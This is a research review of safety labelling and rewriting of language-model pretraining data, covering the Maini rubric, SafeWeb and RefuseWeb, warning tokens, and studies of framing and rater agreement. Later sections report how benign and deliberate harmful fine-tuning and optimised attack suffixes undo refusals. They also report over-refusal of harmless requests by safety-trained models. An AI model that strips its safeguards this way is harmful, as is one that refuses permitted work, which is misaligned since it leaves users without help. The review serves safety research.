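Adding up the five scores can also mean that a more harmful text gets a weaker response than a milder one. A text with a total of 3 or less, and no single score of 3, needs no treatment. A text with a total of 4 to 6, or a single score of 3, gets a content warning. At 7 or more, a language model examines the text and rewrites it if necessary. An article that calls for violence against an ethnic group could score 3 for race and 3 for violence, a total of 6, and stay in the corpus with only a warning. A text with milder prejudice on four dimensions could score 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 and go to the model for possible rewriting.

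The researchers chose lenient thresholds because public-domain text is scarce, they wanted to preserve its historical character, and they expected both the labelling model and the classifier trained on its labels to be too sensitive. Those are good reasons for leniency, but a rule based on the highest single score could be equally lenient without treating breadth as severity.

The classifier, Celadon, has the same weakness as HarmFormer because the researchers tested it mainly against a language model's labels. They used only 15 human-annotated passages to guide the prompt that produced 2 million labels. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large open training corpus whose developers used Celadon to filter harmful content before release. They designed Celadon for historical language and errors in scanned text, and they warn that it may not work on web pages without adaptation.

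### The missing training experiment

Mendu and colleagues left the most important test, training a model on data filtered with their labels and comparing it with models trained on unfiltered data, to future work. No one appears to have published such a comparison since, so there is evidence about how accurately the labels describe pages but not about how filtering with them affects a model.

They did use the labels to test existing models. With HAVOC, they gave six base models (pretrained but without safety training) the openings of passages from web pages, then used the prompt to label each opening and its continuation together. The combined text was labeled Toxic about 12% of the time after a Safe or Topical opening, compared with 76% after a Toxic opening. The second figure is high partly because those openings were already Toxic. Neither figure shows whether a model trained on more Topical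 pages would do better.

Later filtering experiments used labels other than Topical and Toxic. O'Brien and colleagues kept biological knowledge out of a model, but they chose which documents to remove by subject, so their result doesn't show whether a developer should keep Topical pages about drugs or violence while removing Toxic ones.

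## How were safety labels used to build pretraining data?

Maini and colleagues built a pretraining corpus around safety labels and presented it in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They used their 0 to 5 safety score to decide what to do with each web page, then trained models on the result. They also released their prompts and datasets, so readers can trace a page from its score to the text used for training.

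The work started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. A large language model scored a sample of the pages against a written rubric and gave a short reason for each score, such as "financial advice". Two faster classifiers then scored the rest of the collection.

### Reading the 0 to 5 rubric

The rubric measures whether a text is appropriate for "public use, educational environments, or general audiences". These are its six levels, slightly shortened:

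| Score | Label | Content that earns the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | No profanity, adult themes, violence or references to illegal activities |
| 1 | Minimally unsafe | Mild profanity; non-explicit references to alcohol; casual mentions of stressful topics |
| 2 | Slightly unsafe | Minor personal insults; mild medical, legal or financial advice without professional endorsement or disclaimers; brief, indirect mentions of politics, religion or controversial topics |
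| 3 | Moderately unsafe | Stereotypes or prejudiced remarks without aggressive intent; moderate violence; brief mentions of weaponry, self-harm or crimes |
| 4 | Clearly unsafe | Slurs; extremist beliefs; conspiracy theories; detailed references to illegal activities; detailed advice that could lead to harm; encouragement of self-harm or violence |
| 5 | Highly unsafe | Hate speech; violent threats; promotion of illegal or harmful actions, or instruction in them; personal information disclosed without consent |

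A rater gives the highest score that applies and does not add up points.

The scores work more like a film's age rating than a judgment about framing. A page that briefly mentions a robbery gets a 3, the same as a page with a prejudiced remark. If the page describes it in detail, the score rises to 4, the same as for a page that encourages self-harm, so a careful crime report can score worse than a vague one.

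Framing can only raise a score. Words such as "encouraging" and "promotion" appear at the top of the scale, but no line lowers the score of a page that explains a harm, condemns it or records it as history. Good context also can't make up for one bad sentence, because the rater takes the highest score that applies.

The worked example in the prompt doesn't quite fit the scale either. A writer who says "we should overthrow the government" gets a 4 because the text advocates an illegal act, but under the table's wording, promoting an illegal action is a 5.

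The scoring may have been more lenient than the wording. Maini and colleagues told the rater to consider context and tone, and a capable model might ignore a passing mention of a crime in a history lesson. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 4.7% of documents scored 3 or more, while Mendu and colleagues labelled 14.5% of FineWeb pages Topical or Toxic. This is weak evidence of leniency because the corpora differ, but a classifier that gave a 3 to every page mentioning a crime or a weapon would probably have flagged more than 4.7%.

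#### Scoring three of the drug documents

Applying the wording as written to three of the invented documents about methamphetamine gives these scores:

| Document | Descriptions that fit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| News report | Brief mention of a crime (3) or detailed reference to illegal activity (4) | 3 or 4 |
| Harm-reduction leaflet | Detailed reference to illegal activity (4) or instruction in it (5) | 4 or 5 |
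| Production guide | Instruction in an illegal and harmful act (5) | 5 |

The news report can't get a 0, however neutral the reporter is. It gets a 3 if it only mentions the raid and a 4 if it describes the laboratory and the charges.

The leaflet is grouped with the production guide. A rater might reasonably object that the leaflet's advice makes drug use less dangerous, but the description of a 5 has no exception for such advice. The description of a 4 covers detailed medical advice "that could lead to harm", which a cautious rater could easily apply to a page about injecting.

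### What happened at each score

Maini and colleagues used the scores to sort pages into three groups and turned two of them into new text:

| Source | Treatment | Resulting dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pages scored 0 | Keep as written | None |
| Pages scored 1 to 3 | Rewrite with context and warnings | SafeWeb |
| Pages scored 4 or 5 | Turn into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request | RefuseWeb |
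| RefuseWeb dialogues | Turn into articles that teach a moral lesson | Moral Education |

The boundary between scores of 3 and 4 matters most because a rewritten page is supposed to keep the original's information, while a refusal dialogue keeps little more than its subject. Which side a news report about a crime falls on depends largely on how much detail the reporter included. A short report on the drug raid would become a lesson about the raid, while a thorough one could become a conversation in which someone asks for help with drugs and is refused.

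### Rewriting pages as lessons, podcasts and family talks

Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, rewrote the pages with scores from 1 to 3. For each page, software picked one of several prompts at random. The formats in the published prompts are a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a TED-style talk, a script for a YouTube Kids video, a conversation between two friends, and a conversation between a parent and a child. All of these formats are either meant for children of middle-school age or include them as speakers.

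The longer prompts have similar instructions. The model should keep the core ideas but remove or rephrase anything harmful, traumatic or resembling propaganda. It should explain why each sensitive idea is sensitive, immediately before or after introducing it. Most of the prompts also ask for a positive or reassuring ending.

Maini and colleagues reached these prompts by trial and error. An early one asked for a summary with some context and no explicit detail, but the model often skipped critical facts. A second prompt added a disclaimer at the start, but the results were sometimes wordy and still left out important points. They got much better results by asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud. They also had GPT-4o write model answers and suggest changes to the prompts.

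#### Making every sentence safe in isolation

The strictest instruction is that every sentence must be safe even when read out of context. This addresses the problem described earlier, where software splits a page into chunks and separates an extremist's speech from the paragraph condemning it. If each sentence includes its own warning, the warning stays with it wherever the page is split.

The rule makes it hard for the rewriting model to quote anyone. In the news report about methamphetamine, the arrested man's boast would be an endorsement if it stood alone, so a rewrite that follows the rule has to drop or soften it. Quotes like this show that a reporter can repeat a claim without agreeing with it, and a model that learns about crime mainly from these rewrites would see fewer of them.

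The children's style is another drawback, because adults who ask a model about a massacre or an overdose usually don't want an answer written for a twelve-year-old. The prompts also describe the topic as sensitive regardless of the page's score. A recipe that uses wine could get a 1 for mentioning alcohol, and the rewriting model would then have to present it to schoolchildren as a sensitive subject.

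#### Where the responsible framing came from

In this method, the score only selects the pages, and the responsible framing comes from the rewriting prompts. A museum page that already explained a massacre well could get the same score as a blog post full of stereotypes, and the same small model would then rewrite both. Rewriting could clearly improve the blog post but might well make the museum page worse.

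Scoring this way is defensible because an unnecessary rewrite does less damage than an unnecessary deletion, although a poor rewrite can still lose information.

### The lynching postcard

Maini and colleagues give one example of a rewrite. The original is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. Apart from website clutter such as an invitation to comment, it contains only a few sentences, which describe two of the Black victims still hanging and a third on the ground, and mention that such postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States.

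In the rewrite, a child who has seen the postcard asks a parent about it. The parent calls it a sad picture from a painful part of the country's history, uses the word "lynchings", and connects them with racism and a lack of respect for people who are different. The printed excerpt ends there with a note that the conversation continues, so the rest may restore some of what is missing.

| Fact in the original | In the printed excerpt of the rewrite |
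|---|---|
| The lynchings happened in 1920 | "A long time ago" |
| They happened in Duluth, Minnesota | "Our country" |
| There were three victims | "Some people" |
| The victims were Black | Missing, though the parent mentions racism |
| Two victims were hanging and one was on the ground | People "hanging from trees" |
| Postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs | Missing |

The trees aren't in the original. The excerpt also never mentions anyone dying, and the parent's phrase "very hurtful things" could describe playground bullying.

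The most serious loss is the last fact in the table, that people bought pictures of murdered men as souvenirs, which shows how widely the public accepted lynching. In the rewrite, lynching is something that "some people" did because they didn't believe in equality. The rewrite does add two things missing from the original, an explicit moral judgment and racism as a cause. That may be a good exchange for a child of about eight, but a language model also has to answer questions from history students, and this version would give it almost no information for doing so.

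The original page had little wrong with it. Mendu and colleagues would probably call it Topical, because it records racist violence without promoting it. Maini and colleagues don't give its score, but such a page would be sent for rewriting only under a rubric concerned mainly with subject matter. The researchers chose this single example to show the method working, so it can't establish how often other rewrites lose facts. Comparing a random sample of rewrites with their originals and counting the dates, names and numbers that survive would give an estimate.

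### Refusals and moral lessons

The researchers had a language model turn each page with a score of 4 or 5 into a dialogue, without trying to keep the page's information. In each dialogue, a user makes a harmful request based on the page and an assistant refuses. The assistant was meant to acknowledge the request without judging the person, decline clearly, explain the harm, stay respectful and, where appropriate, suggest an alternative. Software often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher, to make the dialogues more varied.

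A second step turned the dialogues into web-style articles for the Moral Education dataset. The prompt required headings, a third-person voice and a focus on the ethical principle instead of the particular request. By then, a model had rewritten each page's text twice, moving it further from the original details each time.

A refusal dialogue works well for the methamphetamine production guide because it replaces the recipe with an explanation of why nobody should help make the drug.

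The same treatment could seriously damage the leaflet. The dialogue might have a user ask how to inject with less risk of infection and an assistant decline because drug use is dangerous. The follow-up article could then teach that giving such advice is wrong. Choo and colleagues criticised two chatbots for similarly refusing to explain how to use wheel filters. The assistant might suggest a clinic instead, which would help a little, but the training data would no longer contain the clinic's leaflet.

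### The warning token

Maini and colleagues also tried marking unsafe text with the warning marker mentioned earlier, a special token. They inserted it at random positions in each passage the scoring had flagged. The number of markers equaled 5% of the passage's length in tokens, or about 50 in a 1,000-token passage. They never put the marker in text they considered safe. They tried rates of 3%, 5% and 10% and got the best results with 5%.

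To steer the finished model, software keeps several possible continuations of its text and checks how likely the model is to produce the marker after each one. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker, then picks from the rest in the usual way, based on the probability the model assigns to the text.

How well this steering works depends on the labels. If the scoring flags both the leaflet and the production guide, the same marker appears in both, and the model is not trained to associate it with the guide's recipe in particular. When someone later asks about clean needles, the software might steer the model away from the advice they need.

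### Who labelled the data?

Every later step relies on the first set of safety scores, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of where they came from. According to the abstract, GPT-4 labelled 10,000 examples. The section on filtering calls the 10,000 examples "expert-annotated", which suggests that human experts labelled them. Shortly afterwards, the paper attributes the scores to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, and the appendix uses that model's scores to test the other classifiers.

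Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reused SafeWeb, RefuseWeb and Moral Education in a follow-up paper, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, and say that GPT-4o-mini produced the safety scores. They are probably right, since all five worked on the original project.

The difference matters to anyone who reuses the scores. Expert labels would be some evidence that people with relevant knowledge had accepted the rubric's judgments. Labels from GPT-4o-mini show only how one model read the rubric. (How reliable such readings are is a separate question.)

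The paper also has smaller discrepancies. Maini and colleagues say they used 12 prompts to make SafeWeb, but they print seven. They give the amount of synthetic data as 100 billion tokens in some places and 300 billion in another. They also say they scored their corpus with two classifiers, one of them built on a base-size model, but the released classifier they link to uses a larger version of that model. A developer who downloads it therefore doesn't get exactly the scorer used to build SafeWeb.

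### Commenting on a page instead of replacing it

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* kept flagged documents and added a reflection to each. A language model wrote these short first-person comments, guided by a constitution (a written set of values for the assistant). For example, the reflection added to a document about a fraud might explain why deceiving people is wrong.

They also added reflections to a random sample of harmless documents with the same total length as the flagged ones. Otherwise, the model might have learned that the assistant's voice appears only near harmful text. The reflections averaged 53 tokens, and writing them for 51.4 million documents took about 13,000 GPU hours.

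Each reflection appears at a random point in the document and responds only to the text before it. The developers set up training so that the reflection does not affect how the model predicts the rest of the document.

The developers instructed the writing model to limit its comments on harmless documents to one short sentence, so a wrongly flagged safety data sheet should keep all its information and gain only a brief remark. The postcard page would keep its date, place and fact about souvenirs, with a moral comment added. But the production guide would also keep every step of its recipe.

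### What developers disclosed in 2026

To get other developers to publish more about their data, Maini and colleagues proposed that every new dataset come with a "data safety report card" showing how its documents are distributed across the 0 to 5 scale and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm appear in it. Outsiders could learn a good deal from the score distribution if they knew what the scores meant. The phrase counts rely on another word list, which includes "suicide hotline" under suicide and self-harm and "defamation lawsuit" under defamation, so a prevention page or a court report could make a corpus look more dangerous.

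*Beam Model Technical Report* discloses much less about safety filtering. The company Reflection trained Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens and released its weights for anyone to download. The introduction says that Reflection filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, but only one paragraph gives details. That paragraph describes the broad filters mentioned earlier and leaves detection of individual harms for later. It gives no rubric, threshold or share of documents removed.

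The same report gives far more detail about other kinds of filtering. Reflection's researchers scored thousands of sample pages from 0 to 4 for quality, using a different prompt for each subject area. They found that a standard set of quality filters would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in the technical web pages they kept. The report has no equivalent figure for safety filtering, which would show how much medical, legal and historical writing was removed along with the harmful material. The company also describes its later safety training in detail, including the ratio of harmless to harmful tasks (1 to 5), so its account of pretraining is probably brief because most of its safety effort went into that later training.

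*From Data to Device* (2026), about a German-first model small enough to run on phones, describes simpler filters more concretely. Its developers removed profane text with word lists and rules, and used a public blocklist called UT1 to exclude web addresses in categories such as adult content, malware and fake news. Because they name the blocklist, outsiders can look up the addresses on it. Neither developer describes a step that separates pages explaining a harm from pages promoting it.

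Beam's brief account fits the pattern that Stranisci and Hardmeier found in their survey of technical reports, though two reports can't represent a whole industry, and companies may do more than they publish. Maini and colleagues' rubric is easier to criticise than Beam's filter mainly because they published it.

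## Did responsible framing in the training data make models safer?

Maini and colleagues trained several 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of their corpus. Models trained on the rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and moral lessons complied with fewer harmful requests than a model trained on raw web text. This is fairly good evidence that the three kinds of data together made a small model safer, but much weaker evidence that responsible framing was the reason.

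### Attack success after harmless training

A newly pretrained model only continues text, so developers usually follow pretraining with instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests and good answers. Maini and colleagues gave their models nearly identical instruction tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. They then gave each model harmful requests from four published test sets and measured its attack success rate, the share of requests it complied with.

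All the models had low attack success rates at this point, so the test showed little difference between them. Differences appeared after benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data (here GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems). Training on data unrelated to safety can still weaken a model's refusals, and here it nearly quadrupled the attack success rate of the model pretrained on raw data. The test is realistic because companies often adapt a model to their own work without meaning to change its safety.

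| Pretraining data | Attack success after benign fine-tuning | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web pages | 38.8% | – |
| Only pages with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| The same, plus moral education articles | 20.0% | −5.1 points |
| The same, plus warning tokens and token-aware decoding | About 8% | About −12 points |

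Surprisingly, removing every page with a nonzero score made the model less safe, as the second row shows. This is the main evidence that a model sometimes has to understand harm to resist it. But removing the pages also changed the mix of subjects in the corpus.

Moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than the rewritten pages or the refusals did, although the researchers describe it as bringing the largest gain. It did bring the rate to its lowest point before they added warning tokens. They added the datasets in one fixed order, so we can't tell from the figures what moral education would do without the refusals.

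The result in the last row depends on SafeBeam, the token-aware decoding method described earlier, as well as on training data. The token still needed to be in the pretraining data. When Maini and colleagues introduced it only during instruction tuning, attack success after benign fine-tuning was about 30%.

### How much of the improvement could be framing?

Pretraining on refusal dialogues directly trains a model in the behaviour that scores well on the test. The 8.5-point fall after adding them shows that the effect can persist through a round of mathematics training, but not that a well-framed history of a drug makes a model safer. The moral education articles have a similar problem because a model wrote them from the refusals.

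The effect of the rewritten pages is better measured against the raw data, which contained the original pages. Attack success was 38.8% with the originals and 33.6% with the rewrites, a difference of 5.2 points. Comparing 33.6% with 43.8% overstates the effect, because the model with the 43.8% rate was trained on almost nothing about sensitive subjects.

Even this comparison changes several things at once. The raw corpus included pages with scores of 4 and 5, which the rewritten corpus left out, so some of the benefit may come from removing recipes and threats. The style also changed. Many of the rewrites were conversations in which a patient adult answers questions, much as a chatbot does, and that format might help refusals last whether or not the adult mentions ethics. The amount of text changed too. For example, the few sentences about the Duluth postcard became a long family conversation.

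The experiment didn't compare a model trained on pages that were originally written responsibly with one trained on irresponsible pages about the same subjects. It therefore doesn't show whether a developer should keep a good museum page as it is, repeat it in the training data, or rewrite it.

### Knowledge and over-refusal

Maini and colleagues also gave the models nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. These are the average and three of the individual results:

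| Pretraining data | Average of nine tests | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web pages | 42.8% | 35.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| Score-0 pages only | 42.7% | 34.6% | 27.1% | 5.7% |
| With rewritten pages | 43.5% | 33.0% | 28.7% | 7.7% |
| With refusals and moral education | 42.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 4.7% |

The averages are nearly the same, and Maini and colleagues conclude that the interventions did no general damage. But the tests aren't sensitive enough to rule out damage to particular subjects. MMLU tests academic and professional subjects with four-choice questions, so guessing would score 25%, and these models did little better. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell by about two points with the full set of interventions. That drop could be due to names and dates lost in rewriting, or to chance.

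Their account of over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, is inconsistent. They gave each model 300 harmless requests on sensitive-sounding topics, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was helpful, unhelpful, a partial refusal or a full refusal. In the results section they report no apparent downside, and a caption there describes the safety-pretrained model as more helpful. In the introduction, however, they acknowledge "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

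The decoding method may explain the difference. In their follow-up, Sam and colleagues tested models on everyday requests. Under ordinary decoding, models given the interventions from early in pretraining complied slightly more often. With SafeBeam, the same models refused slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more often helpful. Everyday requests are an easy test, though, because a model could answer all of them and still refuse to explain how to use a wheel filter.

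### When the interventions began

Sam and colleagues kept the datasets and model size and changed when the interventions started. Their models read only score-0 text at first, then switched to the full mixture after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion training tokens. A fourth model (100%) read only safe text throughout. The best starting point depended on the decoding method:

| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
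|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Requests with an optimised attack suffix | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

(An attack suffix is a string of text that software searches for because it makes the model more likely to comply.)

Under ordinary decoding, the safe-only model was the least safe immediately after pretraining. This agrees with the earlier result for score-0 data, but the two results are hardly independent because the same researchers used the same datasets and a similar model.

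Models that started earlier also saw more rewritten and refusal text, so the effect of timing is mixed up with the effect of quantity. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that more of the text didn't consistently give a safer model. Their reply is reasonable for ordinary decoding, where the model that started at 0% saw the most of this text and wasn't the safest. But quantity could still explain why SafeBeam mostly did best with the earliest start.

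They suggest that a model may need to learn ordinary language before it can learn safety lessons, while SafeBeam needs a strong link between the warning token and unsafe text, which takes longer to build. They didn't test either idea directly, but they found that earlier interventions made it easier for a simple classifier to separate safe from unsafe text using the model's internal activity, especially with warning tokens. The classifier's labels came from GPT-4o-mini's safety scores, so the models had learned something close to the rubric's categories. They could have learned those categories equally well if the rubric had misclassified the harm-reduction leaflet.

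On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the model that had the interventions from the start scored 12.7%, and the safe-only model scored 6.0%. In the original experiment, the safe-only model was slightly ahead, 34.6% to 33.3%. Scores for such similar models differ so much between the two experiments that the tests probably used different settings, and neither set of results is a good basis for claims about how rewriting affects factual knowledge.

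### Does unsafe text have to be well framed to help?

If a model must be trained on harmful text to recognise it, text without responsible framing might be enough. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, so no model lost clean data, and trained each version twice.

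Up to a 20% share, more 4chan text generally made the untreated models more toxic. It also made the toxicity easier to remove. The researchers' main method was steering, which finds the directions in a model's internal activity that go with toxicity and pushes the activity the other way as the model writes. The table gives average toxicity on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Treatment | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
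|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 |

With steering, toxicity was lowest when 10% of the training data was toxic, and it rose again at higher shares. Strong steering made the mixed model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering didn't, and it still left the mixed model less toxic than the clean model was under strong steering.

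Li, Chen and colleagues' explanation is that training on more toxic text gives a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which is then easier to suppress without affecting anything else. They claim to have settled whether developers should filter toxic text, but they tested only small models and one kind of harm, which is too little to support that claim. Their clean corpus, C4, also contains some toxic pages.

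The study varied the amount of toxic text, not its framing, but it suggests another interpretation of the results of Maini and colleagues. Their raw-data model, trained on the unsafe pages as written, had a lower attack success rate than their score-0 model. Exposure alone may therefore account for about 5 of the 10.2 points gained by adding rewritten pages. Framing, style, volume and the missing high-score pages would together account for the rest.

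### Criticism next to the harm

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, ran a more controlled test. They made six copies of a partly trained model with about 1 billion parameters. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, then gave all six the same instruction tuning and preference training. One source was ordinary web text. Another, the safety text, combined harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and criticism or revision of those drafts. A third was normative writing, such as rules for AI behaviour and surveys of people's values.

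After instruction tuning, the web and safety copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training for helpfulness then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. A different kind of training, which rewarded correct answers to an arithmetic task, lowered the rates by 16.9 and 6.1 points. The normative writing gave no consistent protection, although it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text. Criticism attached to a particular harmful answer seems to have helped more than general discussion of values. This fits the modest gain from moral education, whose prompt asked for ethical principles instead of particular requests.

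The safety text worked only when it came last. In another comparison, two copies trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, the copy that trained on the safety text last lost 34.8 points and the other lost 50.7. Sam and colleagues' results don't show whether the effect of early safety text would last without more of it later, because each model that received the interventions kept receiving them until the end of pretraining.

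The protection had drawbacks, as the safety copy refused more harmless requests and did slightly worse on general tests. A separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were. So the safety text preserved a general tendency to refuse more than it preserved an ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The effect also shrank when the model had more earlier training. The same 500 million tokens gave 9.1 points of protection after 49 billion tokens of training, 3.0 after 504 billion (with a large margin of error) and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Maini and colleagues used a much larger share of synthetic text, so this doesn't show that their method would fail in a larger run. But a fixed amount of responsible text may not have the same effect on a model trained on far more other text.

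### Rewriting dangerous facts

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, came closer to holding the facts constant. They invented a small medical world in which drugs have good or bad effects, and trained models with 135 million parameters on sentences about it. They classed a sentence as acceptable if it started from a drug and gave its harmful effect, because patients need to know about side effects, and as harmful if it started from the effect and named a drug to cause it, because that would help a poisoner.

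One model was trained without the harmful sentences, and another was trained on rewrites that described the outcome as dangerous. After benign fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 43.2% for the first model and 62.0% for the second. When the attacker instead supplied the start of the answer, the rates were 30.6% and 43.0%. The first model had probably inferred some of the harmful links by reversing the acceptable sentences, but the second model's training data stated the links directly, along with a warning.

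Removing every sentence about a harmful outcome brought attack success close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. Filtering by subject involves the same tradeoff between safety and accuracy.

The harmful sentences contained operational information, so this result applies more to the methamphetamine production guide than to the admiring memoir. It has little bearing on whether criticism improves a text whose only fault is its attitude.

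Li, Tang and colleagues also attacked the finished model that Maini and colleagues had released. Fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with harmful answers raised the attack success rate above 75% for both this model and their own conventionally trained one. With SafeBeam, the released model's rate was still above 60%. Its pretraining may protect it from losing its safety by accident, but did little to prevent deliberate removal.

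Their own alternative leaves the original text in place and inserts a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after every passage. In the invented medical world, this cut attack success after benign fine-tuning to 2.2% without reducing accuracy. In larger models, it also protected against harmful fine-tuning, but only while the company running the model controlled the process. Without that control, attack success rose from 7.0% to 79.5%.

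### Do taught values survive later training?

The effects of framing may also wear off. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to teach compassion for animals to Llama 3.1 8B, an existing model with 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy on roughly 3,000 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports that present concern for animal welfare as part of good decision-making. A second copy trained on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The researchers then gave both copies general instruction tuning unrelated to animals, and tested them with 26 questions about animal welfare:

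| Unrelated training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The document-trained copy's compassion score fell substantially within the first 2,500 examples, then recovered slightly. By 5,000 examples, it no longer scored higher than the other copy, even though it had been trained on about 27 times as much text about compassion. Its score was still above 50%, so it had kept some of what it learned.

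Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a finished assistant on the documents, so it may have learned less deeply than if the documents had been spread through pretraining. They note that another research group, which started from base models, found that similar effects survived instruction tuning. A language model did the scoring, and nobody has yet compared its scores with human experts' judgments. Even so, the study is a reason to test whether the effects of rewritten corpora survive kinds of later training besides school mathematics.

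### The missing experiment

To find out whether framing matters, researchers would need to train models on the same subjects and the same facts with different framing. They could start with several thousand web pages about drugs, violence and weapons, leaving out any with dangerous operational detail. For each page, one language model would write three versions of equal length in the same textbook style, and people would check that every version kept the original's names, dates and numbers. Five models would then differ only in what they read about these subjects:

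| Model | Text about the sensitive subjects | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|---|
| A | None; unrelated text of the same length | Whether exposure helps (against C) |
| B | Original pages | Whether rewriting helps by itself (against C) |
| C | Neutral rewrites | The baseline for framing |
| D | Rewrites that explain and criticise the harm | Whether responsible framing helps (against C) |
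| E | Rewrites that admire the harm | Whether promotion hurts (against C) |

Model C is the most important addition to Maini and colleagues' work. If C and D were equally safe, style, repetition or exposure would explain the benefit of rewriting, and developers could stop asking small models to moralise. If D were safer than C, a rubric that scores framing would be worth the effort.

A second version should use pages that people wrote, such as a historian's account of a massacre and an apologist's account of the same events. These pairs would never match perfectly, but they would better reflect the choice a developer faces when deciding which pages to keep or repeat.

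Attack success alone would be too narrow a measure for either version, because a model can refuse every request for a recipe and still describe methamphetamine in the tone of the memoir. The researchers should also test the models on the facts in the original pages, ask them harm-reduction questions to check for over-refusal, and have people read what they write about drugs in response to harmless requests.

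Training each model several times would show how much the results vary by chance, and this is practical at a small scale. Li, Chen and colleagues trained each of their models in under 12 hours on 16 graphics processors, so three runs of all five models would take about a week on the same equipment. Showing that a result holds for large models is harder. Maini and colleagues' models had 1.7 billion parameters, and Beam, the commercial model described earlier, has nearly 300 times as many. Larger models might learn the facts from a badly framed page without picking up its attitude, or they might pick up attitudes that smaller models don't. Repeating the comparison at two or three sizes would at least show whether the effect of framing grows or shrinks with size.

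## Do human raters agree on framing when the subject is drugs, violence or weapons?

People usually agree on a text's subject but much less on the writer's attitude to it. Few researchers have measured agreement on framing directly. Most of the figures come from related questions, such as whether a tweet is favourable to cannabis or whether a news article stigmatises people with schizophrenia. We can use these figures to estimate roughly how hard the task is, but not to tell how well raters would do with a good rubric for training data.

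### Two experts and 491 web pages

The most relevant figure is an alpha of 0.77, which measures agreement between the two in-house experts who labelled 491 web pages for Mendu and colleagues. Both had more than five years' experience assessing harmful content such as hate and misinformation. They labelled the pages independently, then discussed their disagreements to refine the guidelines. The agreement analysis came straight after the independent labelling, so 0.77 is probably based on the original labels, but Mendu and colleagues don't say so. If they calculated it after the discussion, it overstates how well two people agree when working alone.

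The figure also covers more than framing, because an expert first had to decide whether a page involved a harm. That decision depends mostly on subject matter, and the researchers had added unrelated pages that were easy to mark as Safe.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much the Safe pages raised alpha. The experts applied 211 Topical labels and 167 Toxic ones. If each label belonged to a different page, the other 113 pages were Safe. Two raters using the labels in those proportions would agree by chance about 35% of the time, so an alpha of 0.77 means the experts agreed on about 85% of pages and disagreed on about 73 pages. If they never disagreed about which pages were Safe, all 73 disagreements would be among the 378 pages about a harm. The experts would have agreed on 81% of those pages, against 51% by chance, which gives an alpha of only about 0.61 for telling Topical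 from Toxic.

The experts' actual agreement may differ from the reported alpha, because some pages had labels for more than one harm and Mendu and colleagues don't explain how they combined the labels into one figure. They also don't report alpha for each harm, so the experts may have agreed less about drugs than about pornography.

### Judging the subject and judging the attitude

Other researchers asked narrower questions about shorter texts, and two of them asked only about subject matter. In *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (2025), two people from a cybersecurity company looked for drug slang in sentences from online forums. In *Understanding public opinion to the introduction of minimum unit pricing in Scotland*, two coders decided whether tweets were relevant to a new minimum price for alcohol.

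Three other studies dealt with attitude. Daniulaityte, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *When ‘Bad’ is ‘Good’*, had two drug researchers code 300 tweets about cannabis and synthetic cannabinoids as positive, negative or neutral. Raters for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) sorted tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Dataset Creation*, had raters grade far-right, jihadist and other posts on how radical they were and how strongly they called for action.

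| Question for the raters | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is it relevant to alcohol pricing? | Tweets | Kappa 0.95 |
| Does it contain drug slang? | Forum sentences | Kappa 0.86 and 0.87 on two forums |
| Is it positive about the drug? | Tweets | Alpha 0.69 |
| Is it negative about the drug? | Tweets | Alpha 0.68 |
| Is it neutral or unidentifiable? | Tweets | Alpha 0.49 |
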